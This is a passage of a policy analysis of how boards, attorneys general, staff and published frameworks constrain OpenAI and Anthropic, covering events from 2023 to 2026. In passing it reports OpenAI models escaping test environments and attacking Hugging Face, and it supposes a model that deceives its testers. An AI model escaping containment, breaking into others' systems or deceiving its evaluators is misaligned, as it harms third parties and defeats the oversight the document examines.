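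The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, but shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit held 26 per cent of the shares, so if every share carried one vote, the other shareholders would have needed about 90 per cent of their own votes to reach two-thirds without it. Shareholders also cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the nonprofit would choose the replacements. Removing directors against the nonprofit's wishes would therefore be difficult, though directors have at least some reason to worry about it.

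If OpenAI breaks its memorandum with California, the state can sue in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no fines. The state's most useful leverage may be clause 22, which makes the attorney general's promise not to object conditional on OpenAI having provided complete and accurate information.

### Two formal delays

In November 2025, Kolter refused to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held back a model, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer under oath in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee had many other times asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted.

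This is direct evidence of an effect at level 3, since by Kolter's account the committee's requests delayed model releases. The requests for data may matter more than the two formal requests, because they suggest that reviewers read what they receive and sometimes find it inadequate, rather than only approving finished plans.

But Kolter was describing his own committee's work. In the quoted passages, he did not name the delayed models or say how long they waited or what changed in the meantime. He could have been describing a two-day delay for a missing document or a three-month delay for new safeguards. Some of the delays may date from before October 2025, in which case the attorneys general preserved a practice that already worked. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it has never asked them for a major sacrifice.

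On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and it began releasing the model within days. The approval right in clause 9 should have applied, so the committee presumably cleared the release. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's safety framework specified no safeguards for models at this level, so outsiders had no published standard for judging the decision. It is unclear how much the committee demanded before it agreed.

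### The case that the oversight is too thin

Shortly before Astra's release, Not For Private Gain checked twenty commitments in the agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It rated OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three, including the duty to consider only the mission. The verdict is fairly restrained for a campaign that had opposed the restructuring. The many presumptions show how little anyone without official powers can check.

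The campaign's main complaint is that the committee lacks the means to do its job. The members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly to give away money, and still had no chief executive in September. The public also does not know whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

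Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and by the campaign's count six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers. Clause 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the board decides which directors qualify.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had already partly replied in court, where he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that it was the company that "ensures safety". On this view the committee needs no research staff because it can call on the company's researchers, whose help clause 13 entitles the nonprofit to receive without charge. Most boards work this way, but the arrangement leaves the committee dependent on managers' candour, as the directors were in 2023.

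On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

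Christiano's appointment met the deadline in clause 14 with about six weeks to spare. The clause calls for "at least one current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that someone on both boards had to give up a seat. Delaware asked only for two directors who are not on the company's board, and even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano satisfies the requirement. Because he was an addition, nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that graded the company a year after the agreements, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The motive matters less than the fact that the committee now has a second member with technical expertise and no seat on the company's board.

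The annual report is more doubtful. Not For Private Gain found none in September 2026 and expected one by late October, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by that date. Clause 17 gives no date for the first report, so the company could claim that it is not yet late, but a promise to report "at least annually" means little if the first year can pass without a report. The report's value will also depend on the company's candour because, as Mint observes, a PBC's board decides what to disclose about the good and harm the company does.

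The attorneys general do not depend on that report, since they can demand information directly. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack. The investigation will be the first serious test of whether the officials who negotiated the agreements will use them. After OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they appealed to the committee and two other oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argued that fear among the remaining staff would weaken safety work. If they are right, the committee will also hear less from the people best placed to warn it.

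### Musk's attempt to enforce the mission

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose through a private lawsuit, a role the law normally leaves to attorneys general. He gave OpenAI about $44 million between 2016 and 2020 and argued that its leaders had taken the money for a charity and then built a business with it. He sued in California state court in February 2024 and in federal court that August.

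Donors usually cannot sue a charity merely because they dislike what it has become, since that would give every large donor lasting control. Musk therefore had to show that OpenAI had wronged him personally. In May 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed some of his claims, including one that OpenAI's leaders had breached their fiduciary duty, but let him pursue claims of fraud and unjust enrichment. According to Obsolete, she also indicated that she could have blocked the restructuring if Musk had standing, the legal right to bring such a claim. The attorneys general did have standing, but California's had declined to join Musk's case in April 2025.

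Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit and that the court remove Altman from its board. This made the case look more like an effort to rescue a charity than to recover money. But Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI had countersued him for allegedly trying to slow it down. A rival can bring a valid complaint for selfish reasons, and charity law relies on public officials partly so that enforcement does not depend on people with such motives.

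On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Limitation periods exist because memories fade and defendants should not have to fear old claims forever, and they apply whether or not a claim is true. For example, a donor who learns in 2019 that a charity has broken its promise to him, and who has three years to sue, will lose if he waits until 2024, even if the charity clearly broke its promise.

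The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose. It also does not bind the attorneys general, because they were not parties to the case, and the agreement has no effect on other litigation (California memorandum, clause 23). The attorneys general have promised not to object to the restructuring, but they can still act if OpenAI misled them or if its directors later neglect the mission.

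Musk lost his lawsuit, but it forced OpenAI's leaders to testify. Without it, the public would not know about the two delays that Kolter's committee requested, or how Taylor sees the nonprofit's role. That puts the case at level 1 on the scale used here. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the case did not change what the company trained or released.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

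Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises it as one. Its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) places this phrase alongside similar promises by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect Anthropic's purpose.

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and chose the first five trustees. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect one director at first and later a majority of the board. Christiano was an original trustee until he left in 2024 for his government post, so he has now served on the main oversight bodies of both companies.

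The trust's publicly known actions are mostly appointments. It chose Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, as a director in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both are experienced executives, and neither is known mainly for work on AI safety. Anthropic's first annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026), which covers its progress toward its charter, ends with a statement from the trustees. Anthropic has produced the kind of report that OpenAI promised California, although it assessed its own progress. The trust is not known to have removed a director, opposed a release or publicly disagreed with management.

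Anthropic's trust probably does not often affect individual models, because it has no direct say over them. To stop a release that the company's managers wanted, the trustees would have to persuade the directors, or replace enough of them and wait for the new board to act. OpenAI's committee can intervene in a single release, but it is less independent than the trust because most of its members also run the company.

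The trust can also be overruled by people who do have a financial interest in Anthropic. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (May 2026) attributed this power to investors, who could remove the guardians with a large enough majority. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing in November as saying that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. After the listing, outside investors are therefore probably less of a threat to the trust than the founders and employees, whose work it is supposed to check.

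### Should anyone be this hard to remove?

Most critics of these arrangements worry that financial pressure will gradually weaken the resolve of the people who protect the mission. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, whose *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* came up in connection with Altman's dismissal, are concerned instead that those people will go too far in protecting it.

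Fried and Reiter's example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. For about twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Lawsuits followed, several US state pension funds sold their Unilever shares, and, by Fried and Reiter's account, the affair contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever then transferred the rights to sell the ice cream there, so the board had hurt investors without stopping the sales.

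Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where the directors put the company at risk, lost their seats and weakened the cause of safety, since several prominent safety researchers later resigned. The argument has force because even someone who cares only about safety, and not about investors, should want guardians who can tell when a fight will end badly.

Supporters reply, as Governance Intelligence reports, that advanced AI could endanger society in ways that ordinary corporate governance cannot handle. Shareholders who dislike a risk can sell their stock or vote against a director, but a member of the public whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack has no vote. Giving investors the final say would protect people who chose to take the risk at the expense of people who did not. OpenAI's early investors had agreed in writing that the mission came first.

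Events since 2023 are also some evidence against Fried and Reiter. OpenAI's safety committee has, by its chairman's account, delayed models several times without a revolt by staff or investors. It could do so because it made limited requests about particular products, through a procedure that managers already accepted. The dismissal of a chief executive had none of these advantages. The published complaints about the committee and the trust have so far been about too little oversight, although any overreach in private might not have become known either.

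Fried and Reiter make a stronger argument when they ask who supervises the people responsible for oversight. OpenAI's directors at least answer to two attorneys general. Anthropic's trustees elect one another and have no comparable supervisor, and the override is the main check on them. Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch" and accept that it has a drawback. It limits the damage that reckless trustees could do, but it could also be used against careful trustees just when they were blocking something very profitable.

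## Resignations, warnings and whistleblowing by staff

Directors, trustees and attorneys general learn most of what they know about an AI model from the staff who build and test it. Staff can also press the company directly by resigning or speaking out, and at OpenAI and Anthropic they have often done both. In 2024, such pressure made OpenAI drop contract terms that kept former staff quiet. There is much weaker evidence that staff warnings have changed what a company trained or released.

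### Leaving and speaking

Employees who object to what their company is doing can leave or speak up, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice. When employees leave, the company loses scarce skills, which may set back a project that few other people understand. Speaking up gives outsiders information they lack. For example, a tester can tell a regulator whether the testers had enough time, which the regulator can't learn from reading the company's safety report.

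An employee who threatens to resign has the most leverage before she leaves. Once she has left, the harm to the company is done, and it gains nothing by meeting her demands. She also no longer attends the meetings where she could object. Suppose ten people review each new model and a release needs seven votes, so four sceptics can block it. If two of them resign in protest and the company replaces them with enthusiasts, the release passes with eight votes.

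Competition for staff makes resigning easier but less effective. A researcher who can find another job within a week can credibly threaten to leave, but if she joins a rival, the same work continues there. PC Gamer lists several researchers who left Anthropic early in 2026 and stayed in or around the industry. One of them, Dylan Scandinaro, went to OpenAI to run the team that assessed catastrophic risks.

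Developers pay their staff partly in shares that become theirs only after a period of service, so someone two months short of that date has good reason to wait before resigning or speaking out. Confidentiality agreements limit what former employees can say, and those who speak anyway may fear for their careers. Google fired Margaret Mitchell after she protested against the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru. Mitchell told a Senate hearing in 2024 that a whistleblower is "you and you alone against a company making a ton of money", the San Francisco Public Press reported.

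### The founding of Anthropic and the end of Superalignment

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with them in 2021. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that the company has since presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading developers. The founders made no public demand of OpenAI when they left, and nothing published shows that their departure changed OpenAI's plans. The departure therefore counts as level 0 on the scale used here.

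The resignations from OpenAI that led to Anthropic's founding had a large effect on the industry, though it is hard to say whether they made AI safer. Anthropic gave cautious researchers another place to work and a company in which to try out stricter rules. It also became a strong competitor to OpenAI, and employees of both companies now cite competition as a reason neither slows down.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike left the company in May 2024. Together they had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Press reports in 2024 said that the team never received close to that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. The promise set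 no yearly amounts, so until OpenAI dissolved the team, it could have claimed to be late rather than in breach.

According to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024), Leike wrote that safety had lost out to "shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities. OpenAI moved his team's remaining members into other research groups. Less than ten days later, it announced the Safety and Security Committee and said it was already training its next frontier model. The resignations are not known to have delayed that training.

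The new committee was a change of procedure (level 2). It looked unimpressive while Altman sat on it, but it later requested the two delays that its chairman described in court. The resignations may have helped to create the only internal body at OpenAI known to have held back models. Only the timing supports this, and OpenAI may already have been considering a committee after the turmoil of November 2023. Leike later joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own AI company.

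### OpenAI's exit agreements

The resignations also led reporters to ask why other former OpenAI employees said so little. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, told the Senate in September 2024 that signers also had to keep the agreement secret. Outsiders could therefore have assumed that former employees were silent because they were satisfied with the company.

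OpenAI backed down within days of the press coverage. It said it would not take back vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it. This is the clearest level 2 effect that OpenAI's staff have achieved, because the old terms, the new terms and the date of the change are all known.

This demand was easy to win because it had three advantages, and few safety complaints have any of them. Kokotajlo and others had documents that reporters could read, so OpenAI could not dismiss the complaint as a difference of opinion about risk. The company gave up little by conceding. The terms also threatened the savings of every employee who might one day leave, including those who were not particularly worried about AI.

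In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because it protects reports of illegal conduct and much of what they feared was legal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms against criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to accept public disclosure if every other route had failed.

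OpenAI responded with general statements about the value of debate, which counts as level 1. The letter probably had more influence on legislators, since California later required large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel much like the one the signatories had proposed.

A month later, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment. The SEC prohibits companies from using contracts to discourage people from reporting possible violations of securities law. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. OpenAI replied that its policy protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. That is level 1, and it is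 unclear whether the SEC took the matter further. People worried about AI had to rely on a rule written to protect investors because no rule dealt with their actual concern.

### The reported end of the Preparedness team

Companies can also weaken the position of safety staff by reorganising them. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. By TNW's count, it was the third safety team OpenAI had disbanded, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left the company the same month.

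OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. It says that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its new head of safety. Both accounts describe specialists who each cover one kind of risk, but they differ over whether a team still looks at all of these risks together. Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, now works on AI that improves itself.

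There is a reasonable case for spreading safety work across teams. Engineers may never read a central safety team's assessments, however careful, but a biologist who works beside the people training a model can raise a problem before later work depends on it. TNW says that many organisations have moved their computer security staff in this way and considered it an improvement. OpenAI slowed the development of its next model in August, after the reported change, so it retained some ability to restrain itself without the team.

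But a specialist inside a product group depends on that group's managers for promotion and time. Some dangers also involve more than one specialism. A model that is mediocre at biology and good at deceiving its testers may be more dangerous than a specialist in either area would conclude alone, so somebody has to put the two findings together. Jain could do this if she has enough staff and the authority to delay a release, but OpenAI has not described either.

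Management decided on the reorganisation, and no staff objection is known to have altered it, so it counts as level 0 for staff influence. It matters more for later disputes, because reporters can ask why nobody listened to a named team's warning that a model was unsafe, but outsiders will find it harder to trace a warning that passed between individuals in several departments.

### The July letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

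Also in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for tools for slowing the pace at which AI automates its own development. Roughly a hundred times as many people signed it as had signed the 2024 letter, and most of the 2026 signatories still worked for the companies concerned.

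Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the growing concern the letter expressed. If so, the letter contributed to an effect at level 3. But the companies had just discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, which would have been reason enough to stop and investigate. OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The letter on its own can be credited only with an effect at level 1.

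On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but carried on because they trusted no rival to be as careful. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

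Coxon's finances make it hard to believe that his warning was advertising. Sceptics often treat such warnings that way, reasoning that a product that might end the world must be very powerful. But Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He did still own shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company of recklessness, so he was unlikely to be advertising it.

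Coxon's claims were narrower than most of the headlines. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to race would eventually lead companies to cut corners. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He offered an insider's judgment and a report that senior colleagues were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press, but he gave investigators no undisclosed document or rule violation to pursue.

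Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic confirmed part of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also said he considered the risk from present models low, a qualification that NDTV quotes but many reports left out. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

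These opinions were not new. Nolan points to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of it. Coxon and his colleagues drew more attention than the survey because they gave their names and worked at the company best known for caution.

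Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes how the resignation and these statements put pressure on Congress. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Two of the main bills before the House dated from July, so Coxon had not prompted them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also backed a slowdown two days before Coxon resigned. Coxon probably brought forward a public argument that executives were already having in private, which is level 1. No published source links his departure to a particular change in training or release.

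### What whistleblower law protects

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that their employer is breaking the law. This works fairly well in old industries, where legislators have had decades to turn known dangers into rules. An employee at a chemical plant who sees a missing safety valve, for example, can usually cite the regulation that requires one. But there may be no regulation for an AI researcher to cite if they believe a test environment is too weak to contain a new model.

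Like most whistleblower laws, California's general statute protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. In September 2025 the state added Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on frontier AI that also covers reports of serious dangers that may be legal. According to the text published by FindLaw, employees with reasonable cause to believe that a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety exists may report it if it stems from what the law calls a catastrophic risk. They may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate.

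This protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a court could read the phrase broadly, to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly, to include only part of a safety team. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. A catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

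SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger before any harm has occurred, and a reasonable belief is enough even if it later proves mistaken. The San Francisco Public Press, which traced how legislators narrowed the bill in early September 2025, concluded instead that it protects warnings only after harm has occurred, except where an employee correctly predicts a catastrophe. Death and injury do appear in the definition of a critical safety incident in FindLaw's text of the law, but that definition determines which employees are covered, not what they may report. The threshold for a reportable danger is still a serious obstacle, because an employee would have to judge in advance whether an escaped model might do $1 billion of damage or only $900 million, and her job could depend on that judgment.

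SB 53 also indirectly protects employees outside the covered group. It requires large developers to follow their own published safety rules and forbids them to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who reports a breach of these duties is reporting a violation of law, so the general whistleblower statute protects her.

| | California's general statute | SB 53's added protection | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
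|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
| What they may report | Violations of law | Dangers from a catastrophic risk | Violations, security weaknesses, and "substantial and specific" dangers |
| To whom | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | The attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate | Congress, the Justice Department, superiors |
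| If the company retaliates | Damages, court orders against the company, and a fine of up to $10,000 | The same | Reinstatement and double back pay |

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden on the company helps employees because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 would probably not have helped her, because its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover harm to children from a consumer product.

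SB 53 also does little about the pressures that staff exposed in 2024. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general, but the law does not address taking back equity. It also doesn't protect anyone who speaks to the public, so it would not have covered Coxon's post. The anonymous internal channel may be more useful, because the company must update the employee every month and share the reports with its directors every quarter. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that a company could often guess who had sent a report, and the law does not forbid it to try. It is also unclear what action the attorney general could take against the company if an employee reports a danger that breaks no law.

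Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version. He told the San Francisco Public Press that very broad protection could invite unfair accusations and expose trade secrets. The concern about secrets is strongest for disclosures to the press and weaker for reports to an attorney general, though SB 53 does not require officials to keep those reports confidential.

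Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades. If someone at OpenAI had foreseen that a model would break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face, SB 53 would have protected her warning only if she was a covered employee and expected catastrophic damage. Grassley's bill would require only a reasonable belief in a substantial and specific danger. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could also win her job back with double the pay she had lost.

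In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. His bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

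Legislators could also close part of the gap by making more dangerous conduct illegal. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care, under which developers would have to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. An employee who saw a developer fail to take such steps could then report a breach of the law, even if no rule mentioned the particular danger.

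### Why staff restored a chief executive but rarely stopped a model

In November 2023 about 97 per cent of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within two days the board had agreed to take Altman back. No resignation over safety has had nearly as much effect, and much of the difference is due to the number of people involved. OpenAI could not have operated with 25 people, but it could replace Leike, and Coxon's colleagues could cover for him. Many people signed the July 2026 letter, but they worked for several companies and are not known to have threatened to stop work.

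The employees in 2023 also threatened to leave while they could still change their minds, so the board could keep them by giving in. Leike and Coxon had already left when they made their case, so their employers could not win them back by changing a training plan. Resigning first made them more credible to the public, because they had given something up, but it left them with less bargaining power.

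Staff had financial reasons to want Altman back in 2023, but their financial incentives usually discourage them from pressing safety demands. Altman's return protected a share sale that could make many employees rich, and Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left. An employee who demands a six-month delay on safety grounds may reduce the value of her own shares and those of everyone she asks to join her. If she loses her job, the companies most eager to hire her are competing to develop the same technology.

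A company can also appear to meet a demand to put safety first more easily than a demand to reinstate an executive or change a contract. It can form a committee or publish an essay, and its critics may need years to find out whether anything changed. By contrast, everyone could see whether Altman was chief executive again, and every former employee could check whether OpenAI had released her from her contract. A more specific safety demand, such as no further training until an outside tester has checked the containment, would be harder to satisfy with words.

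This comparison may understate what safety staff achieve, since managers who expect resignations may quietly drop a reckless plan. The 2023 letter also shows that staff can overpower a board, which is worrying if the board is more cautious than they are. Still, the comparison suggests that a stronger safety protest would need a few hundred of the people required for a particular training run. While still employed, they would refuse together to continue until the company met a condition they could check. No group at a frontier developer is known to have tried this.

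## Published safety promises, reputation and the pauses of 2026

A developer can also set conditions for itself by publishing rules about when it will hold back a model. Most frontier developers have done so since 2023, but several later rewrote their rules to promise less. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their most important work for days or weeks in August and September 2026. OpenAI's published rules explain part of what it did, but the discovery that its own models had attacked another company explains more.

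### How a published promise could bind a company

Developers usually publish their safety rules in a safety framework. A typical rule names a threshold, such as a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a safeguard the company must have in place before releasing a model that reaches that threshold. Outsiders can compare the rule with what the company does. A company that breaks its rules may lose customers and staff, and legislators may decide that promises are not enough.

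The strength of this threat depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose a company would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before its safeguards were ready, but would lose $2 billion in business if the public found out. With a 50% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $1 billion, which is more than the company would gain by breaking its promise. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is $200 million, so breaking the promise would be profitable on average.

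Vague wording helps a company as much as secrecy does, because a company that promised only "appropriate" safeguards can deny that it broke its promise. A company can also amend an inconvenient promise before having to keep it. The change may bring a day or two of bad press, but nobody can accuse the company of breaking the old rule.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to let outside experts test their systems, to protect the files that contain a trained model, and to report publicly on what their models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) later scored sixteen signatories on public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average was 53 per cent overall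 and only 17 per cent for protecting model files, though the latter may understate the companies' security because they have good reason not to disclose its details.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks and to define the level of risk they would not accept. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. None of the six is known to have faced significant consequences.

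Several reports on new models were late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish even a short account of its tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promise. xAI released Grok 4 that July without the report its framework had led readers to expect, and published one the following month. Stelling and colleagues add that a draft of xAI's framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, published in August, omitted them. Its readers could no longer tell that Grok 4 had exceeded them, though this does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of the model.

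### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the company's decisions about them. Scores for each criterion range from 0, if the framework does not mention it, to 100 per cent. One researcher scored three of the groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

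The governance score covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what part auditors, the board and public reporting play.

| | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve companies | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

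The last row suggests that companies could promise much more than they do, since at least one competitor has already adopted each provision counted there. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established practice from other industries without waiting for new research. Most frameworks name no senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision.

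The scores rate documents, so a careful company that writes little can score lower than a careless one that writes well. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Other rankings differ. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The study's most useful finding is that, for most of the twelve companies, an outsider could rarely show that the company had broken its promise.

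### How developers loosened their promises

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. Previously it had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. If several companies have such a clause, once one of them releases a dangerous model, the others may release similar ones, so the protection depends on the judgment of the least careful company.

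Anthropic went further in February 2026. In a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it withdrew its pledge to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

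This argument has some merit, since a pause achieves little if customers and researchers move to a less careful rival. But a promise to pause is most needed when rivals are close behind, because that is when pausing hurts the company most. A pledge that lapses at that point changes little about what the company would have chosen anyway. Anthropic also knew it had competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. SaferAI scored the earlier version of the policy, so Anthropic's lead in the table does not reflect this change.

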